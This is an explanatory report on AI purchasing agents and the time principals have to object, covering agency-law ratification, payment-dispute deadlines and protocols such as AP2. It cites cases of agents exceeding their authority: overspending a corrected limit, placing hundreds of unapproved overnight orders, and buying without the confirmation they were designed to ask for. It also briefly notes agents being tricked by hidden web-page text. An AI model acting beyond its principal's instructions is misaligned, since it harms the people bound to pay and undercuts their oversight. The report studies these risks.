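# The lost review window: AI agents that transact faster than their principals can object

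## What the review window is and who depends on it

Much of commerce is done by people acting for someone else, such as a buyer who orders parts for a manufacturer or a broker who sells a client's shares. Lawyers and economists call the person or organisation they act for the principal, and the one who does the work the agent. Under the standard American statement of the law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the agent acts "subject to the principal's control", and the principal needs time to exercise that control. The review window is the time between an agent's act and the moment when nobody can any longer stop or undo it at acceptable cost. If a manufacturer finds that its buyer has ordered a thousand valves instead of a hundred, it can ring the supplier while the window is open, but once the window closes it owns all thousand.

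Some of this work is now done by AI delegates, which are AI systems with authority to negotiate, buy, pay or contract for a principal. A delegate can make thousands of commitments before anyone checks them. The principal's exposure is the total value the delegate commits before the principal notices an error and stops it. Principals depend on the review window most directly, but sellers and banks also have a stake in it, and they often prefer a shorter one. A supplier that has shipped goods, for example, faces uncertainty for as long as the buyer may back out.

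### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

In an example from the trade press article *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (PYMNTS, 2026), a person who tells an AI delegate to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not each choice the software makes within it. What happens next depends on the payment system. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments by AI agents, is detailed enough to follow step by step.

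In the first stage, instruction, the delegate drafts a set of limits, and the user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary predictable code with no language model in between. The user confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, which produces two signed permissions, or open mandates. One covers what the delegate may buy and the other covers how it may pay. The recommended expiry is as short as the task allows. AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains that the limits have to be tight because software agents are not deterministic, so even a well-behaved one needs narrower constraints than a human user would. The user has full control up to this point, and can refuse, lower the budget or shorten the expiry without penalty before leaving.

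The delegate then commits to a purchase without the user. It finds a package, and the merchant's system returns a signed checkout that states the exact basket and price. The delegate uses its own cryptographic key to sign a closed mandate for that one basket. The credential provider, which is the firm that holds the user's payment details, checks the closed mandate against the open one and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the basket against the user's limits and starts the payment. Code does all of this checking. The user must approve the closed mandate personally if the merchant or the credential provider returns an error for an unresolved constraint, but the sequence has no other step for the user. The contract is still valid, because under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed"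 what they did. That rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

The next step is notice to the principal, but no step listed in AP2's *Flow Examples* sends anything to the user. The payment receipt goes to the delegate, the credential provider and the payment network, and the merchant's own receipt goes to the delegate. The flows are only illustrations, and a delegate could forward the receipt a second later. But the user would then have to rely on the software that made the purchase, or on a bank alert, to learn about it.

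Settlement finality is the point after which a payer cannot recall a payment without the recipient's consent. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a committee of central banks, treats it as a legally defined moment. Some payment systems reach finality immediately. Others settle payments in batches at set times, which can leave a few hours in which a bank might still withdraw an instruction. Card payments can be reversed for much longer. Spark's *Payment Finality*, a vendor's explainer and so a weak source, gives up to 120 days for a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a payment, and longer for some categories. By the time a payment is final, a hotel may also have turned other guests away, so a refund would no longer restore everyone to where they started.

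The last stage is dispute. A user who finds the wrong holiday on a bank statement may try repudiation, a principal's refusal to be bound by an agent's unauthorised act. The opposite is ratification, in which a principal later accepts such an act and is bound as if they had authorised it from the start. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), a lawyer's commentary from Stanford Law School, suggests that a customer who had the chance to correct an error and let it pass has arguably ratified it. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to prove whether the act was authorised. The record helps the user if the delegate broke a limit, but if the delegate stayed within every limit and still booked a bad hotel, it shows an authorised purchase.

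Banks and merchants are already preparing for the dispute stage. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible to the bank for the resulting transactions unless the user had told the bank that the permission was withdrawn or the bank breached its own security procedures. Wells Fargo told customers in November 2026 that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). The same week, Shopify, whose software runs online shops, announced that merchants would get more evidence for fighting chargebacks on orders from AI agents (PYMNTS, *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks*, 2026). A principal who wants to avoid a dispute has to act earlier.

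### Time, knowledge and power

A review window works only if the principal has time before the agent's act becomes final, knows what the agent did, and has the power to stop or undo it. Any one of these conditions can be missing while the other two are in place.

Power is the easiest to overlook. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical company that sends a procurement agent to bargain with suppliers of server hardware, with authority to spend up to $20,000. The talks last for days. Partway through, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes a deal above the corrected limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's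 dispute process. The principal had days to object and knew exactly what was wrong, but the correction never reached the agent. A second check of the agent's authority at the moment of commitment would have prevented the purchase.

A principal's lack of knowledge can be harder to notice than a lack of time. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a banking conference, reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The shopper may also fail to notice an error. In a user study in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who thought a given failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it less noticeable than did those who had. Some of them may have encountered the failure without noticing it, though the ratings don't show how many errors people would actually catch. American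 courts also treat knowledge as a requirement separate from time. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*, a principal ratifies an act only by making a conscious decision with full knowledge of the relevant events.

As Kolt (2026) writes in *Governing AI Agents*, monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. Reid and colleagues accordingly want reviewers to have the authority to halt an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions it has prepared but not yet carried out. Without that authority, a reviewer can approve but has no real means of intervening.

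Finally, the review window has to come before the meaningful decision. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a request for approval can arrive after that decision has been made. If an agent buys non-refundable flights and then asks its user to confirm the hotel, the user can choose the hotel but has very little say over the rest of the trip.

### Where the time used to come from

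Human agents work slowly enough that nobody had to design a delay for review. A purchasing officer places a handful of orders in a day and none at night. Each order creates paperwork that someone in accounts may query, and a colleague at the next desk may overhear the call. Two or three other people have often come across a mistake before the officer has had the chance to repeat it many times.

Formal supervision depends on the same slowness. Kolt lists ongoing supervision and periodic performance reviews as the usual methods for employees, and audits, shareholder meetings and reporting duties as the usual methods for companies. An annual audit is a sensible check on a person because one person can do only so much damage in a year. Payment systems also added delay, largely by accident. In deferred net settlement, banks add up what they owe one another over a cycle and pay only the difference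 at the end. Netting is meant to cut the number and value of transfers, and any hours it leaves to reconsider a payment are a by-product.

Even before AI agents, principals could rarely monitor their agents completely, as Kolt notes, partly because they hire agents for skills they lack themselves. A client often cannot tell at the time whether an investment adviser has chosen well. Contracting by machine is also older than today's AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's definition of an electronic agent already covers automated ordering in supply chains. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the worry about machines acting too fast for their users to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that its user lacks the information to intervene before the action is complete. Wiener concluded that the purpose put into such a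 machine had better be the one its user really desires.

### What AI delegates change, and what they leave alone

Reid and colleagues observe that when software acts for both buyer and seller, the review window may close too quickly for a principal to intervene unless someone has deliberately built in points for review. Volume adds to the problem because an organisation can run many copies of one agent, which share any flaw, whereas employees make different mistakes from one another. On a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman discussed the class actions that could result when software repeats a single error across thousands or even millions of transactions.

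Software also keeps working after its principal goes home. An agent that goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday can run for 63 hours before the office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, and at one order a minute it would place 3,780 orders in that time.

The change in payment systems may matter as much as any of this, since buyers may lose the ability to reverse a payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) covers systems through which AI agents pay for data access and digital services in stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers tie to the value of a currency such as the dollar. McCormack and Hoffman also mentioned stablecoins as a case where automated payment can be irreversible. A buyer who pays that way may have no card issuer to ask for a chargeback, so an error that would have been an annoyance on a credit card can become a loss.

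According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), current practices in online commerce appear robust to errant agents, despite some early errors. That is fair for a shopper who buys shoes by card from a large retailer and can return them or request a chargeback. It applies poorly to agents that pay one another in irreversible tokens, so the size of the danger depends largely on which of these two settings grows faster. In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted still mostly kept their outward-facing agents on narrow, tightly guarded tasks, though consumers had begun to run agents with far more freedom.

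AI delegates can report every act to the principal as it happens, so a principal could know more about a delegate's dealings than any manager ever knew about a purchasing department's. PYMNTS describes an open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, that records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves. But a principal who receives ten thousand instant reports has a complete record and knows very little of what is in it. Attention also declines when a person has to approve many requests in a row, which is called approval fatigue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how overseers who receive verification requests too often may end up approving them by habit, without proper checks.

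People can still control fast agents in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the responsible person write or approve the rules beforehand, and that software apply them to each act before it executes. AP2's open mandates work similarly. This approach suits errors that somebody foresaw, but a mistake in the limits themselves, like the extra $10,000 in the procurement case, passes every check, and only a person who looks again will find it.

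### Delay, limit, group

Designers and regulators can restore part of the review window in three ways. The first is delay. A hold, also called a clearance period, is a fixed interval between an instruction and its execution during which the principal can cancel. A cooling-off right lets a party withdraw from a contract for a set time after making it. The second is to limit activity. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take per unit of time, and a velocity limit, its counterpart in fraud control, caps the number or value of payments from one card, account or device within a time window. The third is batched approval, in which one human decision covers a set of actions or a whole plan.

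All three remove some of the benefit of delegating, and a person who must confirm every action may save little effort. Much of the evidence on whether the tradeoff is worthwhile comes from outside AI. Statutes and court decisions fix how long a principal has to object, and formal models provide estimates of what an agent can commit in the meantime. Accident reports, especially on automated trading, show what happened when nobody stopped the software soon enough. Card networks, banks and exchanges have years of experience with limits and delays. The evidence on whether people use the chance to review comes from experiments and the usage records of AI products.

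## What agency law says about objecting in time

Principals have no general right to change their minds about a deal that an agent made for them. If the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted the deal, it had actual authority, and the principal is bound as soon as the agent agrees. The principal is also bound if the agent had apparent authority, which exists when the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose the manufacturer in the valve example had privately told its buyer to stop at a hundred valves, but had always paid for whatever the buyer ordered. The supplier could reasonably trust an order for a thousand, and the manufacturer might well owe for all of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals who want to escape a deal therefore usually argue that the agent was never theirs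 or that it went beyond its authority.

Withdrawing authority also takes time to work. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and apparent authority lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. In the Australian procurement example, the principal's correction never reached the agent, and the supplier had no reason to doubt the agent's authority. The purchase may therefore have bound the principal even though a person had already objected to it.

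### How a principal ratifies

Where the agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can ratify the deal or repudiate it. Sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the Restatement cover ratification. The Restatement is a private body's summary of American case law and is not binding, but courts rely on it. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied it as the federal common law of agency in a case about an unlawful text message, according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. The plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified a text that another firm sent. The court disagreed because, under section 4.03, a principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was its agent or purported to be.

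Under section 4.01, the principal ratifies an earlier act by expressing assent to it or by behaving in a way that reasonably implies assent. The manufacturer might write to the supplier to accept the thousand valves, or start fitting them to its machines. Section 4.04 requires the principal to have legal capacity when it ratifies.

Ratifying normally releases the agent from the principal's claims, but section 4.02 of the Restatement makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can file a claim in the borrower's bankruptcy and still pursue the agent. DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, discusses the exception in *Ratification*.

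The principal also has to know the material facts and consent to something specific. DeMott cites *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's car accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to find ratification without further investigation of the facts, because nothing in the paperwork the client signed indicated that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement.

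Payment is equally ambiguous when the principal does not know what it is paying for. Chest of Books' *Sec 985 What Amounts To Ratification*, a reposted extract from an old treatise and so a weak source, gives the example of an unauthorised promise to pay an employee's rent as well as wages. A company that pays the wages without knowing about the rent has not ratified the promise. Under Section 4.06, however, a principal who ratifies despite realising that it lacks some of the facts takes the risk of what it does not know.

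Under section 4.07, ratification must cover the whole transaction. The manufacturer cannot keep 400 valves at the bulk price and refuse the other 600, because that would hold the supplier to a contract it never made. If the manufacturer ratifies the deal, it is also responsible for how the buyer got it, including any lie the buyer told the supplier to get the price.

Finally, under section 4.05, a principal loses the power to ratify once events would make ratification unfair to the third party. If the supplier calls off the deal on Tuesday, the manufacturer cannot ratify it on Wednesday. A material change in circumstances can have the same effect. If a warehouse burns down after an agent sells it without authority, the owner cannot then ratify the sale and bind the buyer.

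### When silence binds

A principal who learns of an unauthorised act and says nothing has not normally consented to it. DeMott points out that silence does not indicate a wish to accept the act, even if the principal knows every material fact. But silence may count as acceptance if the other party has learned from earlier dealings to treat it that way, or if the principal has kept the proceeds. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person who knows of the obligation and accepts its benefit has tacitly ratified it. Section 4.08 of the Restatement covers estoppel, where a court may stop a principal from denying ratification if the principal gave a third party reason to believe it had ratified and the third party relied on that belief to its detriment.

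Courts have gone further in disputes between merchants and their brokers. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Robbins v. Blanding* (1902), a customer named Blanding telegraphed a grain firm's travelling agent in April 1900 with an order to sell 700 bushels of flax for October delivery. The agent was away, so the firm carried out the order itself. It wired Blanding the same day, then wrote that it hoped this was satisfactory. He answered neither message. In June the firm asked him for margin, a deposit against losses, and he objected to the deposit but not to the sale. He declared the deal annulled only in mid-October. By then flax had risen by about 60 cents a bushel, and delivering it cost the firm $423.50.

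A jury sided with Blanding, but the court overturned the verdict. It held that he had ratified the sale as a matter of law, even if the firm had lacked authority. A principal with full information has to disavow an agent's act within a reasonable time when silence might harm the agent or an innocent third party, so Blanding could not "keep silent, and speculate" on the price. The court made an exception for meddling volunteers, whose acts nobody has to disavow. A business would struggle to describe software as a meddling volunteer after installing it and giving it a payment card.

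In *Kendall v. Earl* (1896), the California Supreme Court considered a dispute over prunes and almonds that Kendall, a Sacramento grower, had shipped to Chicago merchants with instructions not to sell below set prices without consulting him. The merchants overlooked the instruction, sold at the lower market price in November 1889 and reported each sale by letter. Kendall was travelling, and his clerk wrote back that he would reply in person. He returned around New Year and wrote to the merchants on 2 January about other prunes without mentioning the sales. He first complained in writing in mid-March, more than ten weeks later. He explained that the merchants held $6,000 or $7,000 worth of his other goods and he "was not in a position to raise a row about it".

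The court held that Kendall had ratified the sales and could not recover the shortfall of $678.47. It quoted the jurist Joseph Story, who had written that the effect of silence may depend on the relations between the parties, "the habits of business and the usages of trade". Merchants answered one another's letters, so a merchant who left a letter unanswered for too long had approved its contents. Neither court fixed a number of days. A reasonable time depended on how quickly people in that trade normally replied and on who might be harmed by the delay. The proceeds of the sales also stopped the interest on an advance from the merchants, and the court treated this benefit to Kendall as a further reason for him to object promptly.

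These cases seem to conflict with the usual rule that a contract binds only people who have shown assent. Harris (2024) examines fifteen Supreme Court cases in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* and concludes that courts applying agency law ask whether to attribute the agent's assent to the principal, not whether the principal personally assented. Courts can attribute it if a principal who knows the material facts approves the act, tries to take advantage of it or waits too long to object. On this reading, silence binds principals because they are responsible for what others do in their name.

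The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction requires a conscious and affirmative decision to approve, which is harder to reconcile with the merchant cases. The difference may exist because the instruction also covers claims about wrongful acts, where American courts often use ratification to make an employer liable. A jury may want clearer proof to blame a company for an employee's wrongdoing than to hold a flax seller to a sale.

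### An option at the third party's risk

Agency law hurries principals because delay can harm the other side. DeMott describes the power to ratify as an option, which the principal can exercise after seeing how the market has moved. Suppose the unauthorised order was for 1,000 valves at $10 each. If the market price rises to $12 before the manufacturer decides, it can ratify and get $12,000 worth of valves for $10,000. If the price falls to $8, it can repudiate and buy the valves elsewhere for $8,000. For a contract price K and a market price S at the time of the decision, the right is worth the larger of S − K and zero per valve. This is the payoff of a call option, which the manufacturer got for free. The supplier, who thought it had a sale, may meanwhile have turned other buyers away.

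The principal gains a further advantage if it can ratify in private. In the United States, England and France, ratification can take effect without the principal telling either the agent or the third party. A principal could therefore decide internally and then wait to see whether the deal stays attractive, while the third party has no way to prove that the decision was made. German and South African law require the principal to tell either the agent or the third party.

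DeMott sees the law of ratification as a compromise between respecting the principal's consent and being fair to the third party. Legal systems differ on how much the third party can do about the wait for the principal's decision on whether to ratify. The table draws on her survey and on article 2.2.9 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, as reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*.

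| System | What the third party can do | Limit on the principal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States (Restatement) | Withdraw at any time before ratification | Ratification fails if it would be unfair to the third party |
| England | No right to withdraw | Reasonable time |
| Germany | Demand an answer, or withdraw if it did not know that authority was missing | Two weeks after a demand, silence counts as refusal |
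| Netherlands | Demand an answer within a reasonable period | The right to ratify lapses after that period |
| Belgium | Wait | No fixed limit, but long silence counts as ratification |
| UNIDROIT article 2.2.9 | Set a reasonable period by notice, or refuse to be bound if it neither knew nor should have known that authority was missing | The right to ratify lapses after that period |

Silence can therefore have opposite effects. In Germany, a principal who ignores a demand has refused the deal, while in Belgium, one who stays silent for long enough has accepted it. The Principles of European Contract Law, another set of model rules, at one stage treated a missed reply as ratification, but a later version reversed this. The choice matters more when a principal may overlook hundreds of deals at once, because it determines whether the sellers lose those deals or the principal is bound by them.

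A seller's software could send a notice under article 2.2.9 with every order at almost no cost. But the notice has to go to the principal, and a seller that deals only with the delegate, as in AP2's flows, may not have the principal's address.

### Five hundred orders overnight

Suppose a repair company lets its AI delegate buy spare parts from three approved suppliers. Between 10 p.m. one Monday and 6 a.m. the next day, a fault leads the delegate to place 500 orders of $240 each with 60 unapproved suppliers. That is about one order a minute and $120,000 in all. The delegate logs every order, but the manager who should read the log does not open it until Thursday.

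The suppliers' best argument is that the delegate appeared to have authority, because the company gave it a payment card and an account in the company's name. This argument doesn't depend on ratification, but it would be hard to defend if each order came with a signed mandate listing the three approved suppliers. DeMott notes that a principal who knew of similar acts and let them pass may also have created authority for later ones. If the company had noticed ten purchases from unapproved suppliers in the spring and ignored them, it might have no right to object to the 500.

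If the suppliers cannot show authority, they have to show that the company ratified what the delegate did, which requires that the company knew about it. On Tuesday morning the company has a complete record that no person has read. The delegate's own information can hardly count as the company's knowledge for this purpose, because every principal would then know of every unauthorised act as it happened, and the knowledge requirement would be meaningless. Kolt also points out that an agent has a duty to make reasonable efforts to give the principal the facts it would want, but that it is unclear how anyone would determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". Under the Ninth Circuit's test, at least, the company has not ratified anything by Tuesday.

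An unread log could still count against the company. Kendall's letters reached his clerk about a month before he came home, and the court held his long silence after his return against him. But he did learn of the letters once he was back, so the case does not decide what happens to a manager who leaves a log unopened for three days. The suppliers would have a stronger argument if their order confirmations went to the company's ordinary inbox. Those confirmations would resemble the letter to Blanding much more closely than an internal log does, because businesses expect one another to read their mail. Suppliers could also argue that a manager who saw a $120,000 jump in the card balance on Tuesday, and then approved payment of the bill without looking further, took the risk of not knowing. An unread log probably does not start the time for objecting by itself, but it might when combined with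 an obvious warning sign.

Once the manager opens the log on Thursday, reading it takes more than eight hours at a minute an entry. The company then has a reasonable time to object, which depends on the trade. Sixty days was too long for a flax seller who received his news by telegram and letter. A supplier who confirms an order in seconds and ships it the same afternoon could argue that two days is too long. If courts keep following commercial practice, faster trade may shorten the time to object even though managers read no faster.

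The company can probably keep some of the orders and refuse the rest, because the 500 orders look like separate transactions and the rule against partial ratification applies within each one. Some orders may count as a single transaction, though. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* refers to a section of the state's civil code under which ratifying part of an indivisible transaction ratifies all of it. If 80 of the orders went to one supplier and earned a single volume discount, a court might make the company take all 80 or none.

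The company can profit by choosing order by order. Suppose 300 of the orders were each worth $20 more than their price, and the other 200 were each worth $50 less. As a package they lose $4,000, and the company would refuse them all. Choosing separately, it gains $6,000 and leaves the suppliers with $10,000 in losses. A supplier could withdraw first under the American rule, but it has no reason to until it learns that the delegate lacked authority. A judge who saw the company pick only the bargains might look harder for conduct that amounted to accepting the other orders. If mechanics had fitted some of the parts on Wednesday, the suppliers would argue that the company took the benefit, and the company would answer that nobody there yet knew the orders were unauthorised.

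### Whether software limits can replace the threat of liability

Much of agency law assumes that an agent has something to lose. A human buyer who placed 500 unauthorised orders could lose the job, and if the company repudiated the orders, the suppliers could pursue the buyer. DeMott considers the unauthorised agent's liability one of the foundational doctrines in this area, though she notes that the agent may be unable to pay. Nobody can sue an AI delegate, so if the company can refuse the orders, the suppliers bear the loss unless they can recover it from the delegate's developer or from the company on some other ground. That gives a court a reason to find that the company ratified the orders.

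Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling agents may fail for AI. Monitoring is costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and some of what they do, such as making business decisions for an online shop, is hard to evaluate. He cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who find it odd to rely on people to check systems that are meant to improve on human performance. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they have similar weaknesses, and people who trusted them would be more exposed when they failed. Enforcement is also difficult because fines do not deter software that has no concern for money, and a business that depends on an agent may find it expensive to shut the agent down. Developers could give agents some self-interest so that penalties would affect them, but that would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent.

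Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that Kolt is applying remedies for people to something that is not a person. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and then ask how engineers can prevent them. An agent buys things through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed formats for sending requests from one program to another, and the receiving program can refuse a request. A human agent who is required to report back still has "great room to disobey", while software has little. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to buy works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

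This safeguard would work well for the $24 million book but less well for the 500 orders. A $240 order would never trigger another of their safeguards, a bank alert for any transaction over $250. A $50,000 card limit would stop the delegate after 208 orders instead of 500, even if no one was awake, but the company would still have to decide which of the 208 to refuse, and how soon. If the suppliers sold on invoice, with payment due in a month, the card limit would not stop the delegate.

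Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain any irreversible action before taking it, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. This would let the principal object before being committed, when an objection is most useful, but only if the agent actually asks. They cite a Washington Post reporter whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without checking first, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before significant actions. The reporter found out from a credit card notification. Kolt's doubts about oversight apply to any step that needs a person's attention. Desai and Riedl's case is strongest for limits that another firm's system enforces. Hard limits reduce the amount at stake, but the law of ratification still determines who pays for the transactions that get through.

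This law may not apply to AI agents at all. Under the Restatement an agent must be a person, which includes a company but not a program, and Desai and Riedl stress that software cannot consent to act for anyone. In 2006 DeMott compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If a court took that view, the 500 orders would be the company's own acts. The company would have nothing to ratify or repudiate and would have to rely on other grounds, such as mistake. Kolt thinks such comparisons are no longer accurate.

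Courts do not yet appear to have decided whether a principal can repudiate a purchase because its AI agent exceeded its instructions, whether an unread log counts as knowledge, or how quickly a business has to object to orders that its software placed overnight. The rulings that Desai and Riedl discuss are about other questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but that dispute was about wrong information given to a customer. Statutes set their own deadlines for some payments.

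## Time limits for disputing payments and automated contracts

American payment law replaces agency law's "reasonable time" with fixed periods that depend on how the money moved. Article 4 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted, covers cheques, and Article 4A covers wires and most business transfers. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Another federal rule, Regulation Z, covers credit cards. The deadlines mostly suit a customer who reads a bank statement and finds a payment that a stranger made.

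### Cheques and wires

Section 4-406 of the UCC requires customers to examine their statements promptly and report forged signatures or altered cheques. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration*, a statement need only list each cheque's number, amount and date of payment. If five hundred cheques for $240 were all paid on one day, their entries on the statement could differ only in cheque number.

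A customer who doesn't report a forgery within a reasonable time generally bears the loss from any that the same forger commits after that. BankersOnline, a trade site for bank staff, gives 30 days as the outer limit and describes ten days as the industry standard in account agreements. After a year the customer loses the claim altogether, and in the version of this rule published by the Hawaii State Legislature, that applies even if the bank was also careless. Banks can shorten the one-year limit by agreement. According to the Commercial Division Blog, which covers New York business litigation, the state's highest court held a company to an agreement with CapitalOne that cut it to 14 days.

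Article 4A sets two deadlines for disputing unauthorised wires. Under section 4A-204, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) reproduces, the customer has a reasonable time to report the payment, up to 90 days after the bank's notification. A customer who misses that deadline still gets a refund but loses the interest on it. Under New York's version of section 4A-505, published by the New York State Senate as *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer's Account*, a customer who does not object within a year of receiving the notification cannot recover the payment at all. Both periods start when the notification arrives, so an unread message in a company's inbox would normally start them. Under agency law, by contrast, a principal usually has to know about an act before its silence counts as approval.

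Both deadlines matter only if the payment was unauthorised, which is hard to establish under Article 4A. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a callback, for checking that orders come from the customer. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it complied in good faith, the order binds the customer "whether or not authorized".

Suppose the repair company's delegate had paid its 60 unapproved suppliers by wire and signed each order with a key the company gave it. The bank would show that every signature was valid. Under section 4A-203, the company could still recover the money by proving that nobody it had entrusted with payment duties caused the orders, even indirectly, and that nobody got access through the company. But an employee installed the delegate and gave it the key, so the company would probably have to bear the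 loss from all 500 payments, however quickly it complained.

An instruction given in advance would help the company much more. The bank must also prove that it followed any written instruction limiting the orders it may accept, as long as the instruction did not violate the account agreement and arrived in time for the bank to act on it. If the company had told its bank in writing to pay only the three approved suppliers, it would have a strong claim to a refund of everything the bank paid to the other 60.

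Section 4A-205 covers payment orders sent twice, to the wrong recipient or for too much money. It could help a company whose delegate sent the same payment three times, but only if the company and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the company had followed it, and the bank had not. The company would then have up to 90 days to find and report the mistake. If it reported late, it would owe the bank for any loss the delay caused.

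### Regulation E and the borrowed card

Regulation E gives consumers more protection. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50, and one who takes longer owes at most $500. If the consumer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows it, there is no cap on liability for further transfers made after the 60 days and before the report.

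The consumer pays for these later transfers only if the bank establishes that an earlier report would have prevented them. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives the example of a debit card stolen on a Monday, whose owner learns of the theft that day but reports it only on Friday. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the owner owes $150, which is $50 for the first transfer plus all of the second. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner owes $500, because a report by Wednesday would have stopped the larger transfer.

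Once the consumer complains, the bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*, the bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the account, though it may hold back up to $50 of the credit.

Regulation E excludes most users whose delegate spends everything in one night from the principle that consumers pay mainly for losses they could have prevented by reporting sooner. Under that principle, they should owe very little. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* does not count a transfer as "unauthorized" if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official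 commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given, and it makes the consumer "fully liable" for the transfers.

If a thief makes 40 debit payments of $100 overnight and the card's owner reports the theft the next morning, the owner owes at most $50. This holds even if the PIN was written on the card because, as Benton notes, banks cannot use a consumer's negligence to increase liability. If the owner's delegate makes the same 40 payments, the owner probably owes the whole $4,000, and telling the bank in the morning stops only later payments.

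Users probably can't avoid the exclusion by arguing that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. If the software is only a tool, the consumer initiated the payment, so nobody else did so without authority. If the company that runs the delegate initiated it, that company is an organisation to which the consumer gave access. Users would have a better argument if a criminal took control of the delegate, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The outcome is less clear if the criminal never holds the credentials and only tricks the delegate into paying, for example with text hidden on a web page.

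A consumer can also withdraw an agent's permission without the bank finding out. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The user may have authorised the agent to use the shop account weeks earlier, so it can still present a valid access token at checkout. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider, where neither the retailer nor the payment service can see it.

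### Card chargebacks

Credit cards give users more grounds to object, although the test of authority is still broad. Goodwin explains that a payment is authorised under Regulation Z if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes a delegate that went beyond its instructions. But regardless of who placed the order, a cardholder may also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

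According to *The Next AI Frontier*, a note on AI purchases by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bank that issued the card usually reimburses the customer first. Under the card networks' rules, it can then pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and ultimately to the merchant, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment. By the vendor's estimate given earlier, the customer may have up to 120 days to start this process, and longer for some kinds of dispute.

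A chargeback works well if a delegate's order never arrives, but it is harder to justify when the delegate followed its instructions and still chose badly. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the traveller one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make a connection. The airline can deliver exactly what the delegate bought, so the traveller would have to argue that a usable connection was an unstated condition, which is a complaint about the delegate rather than the airline.

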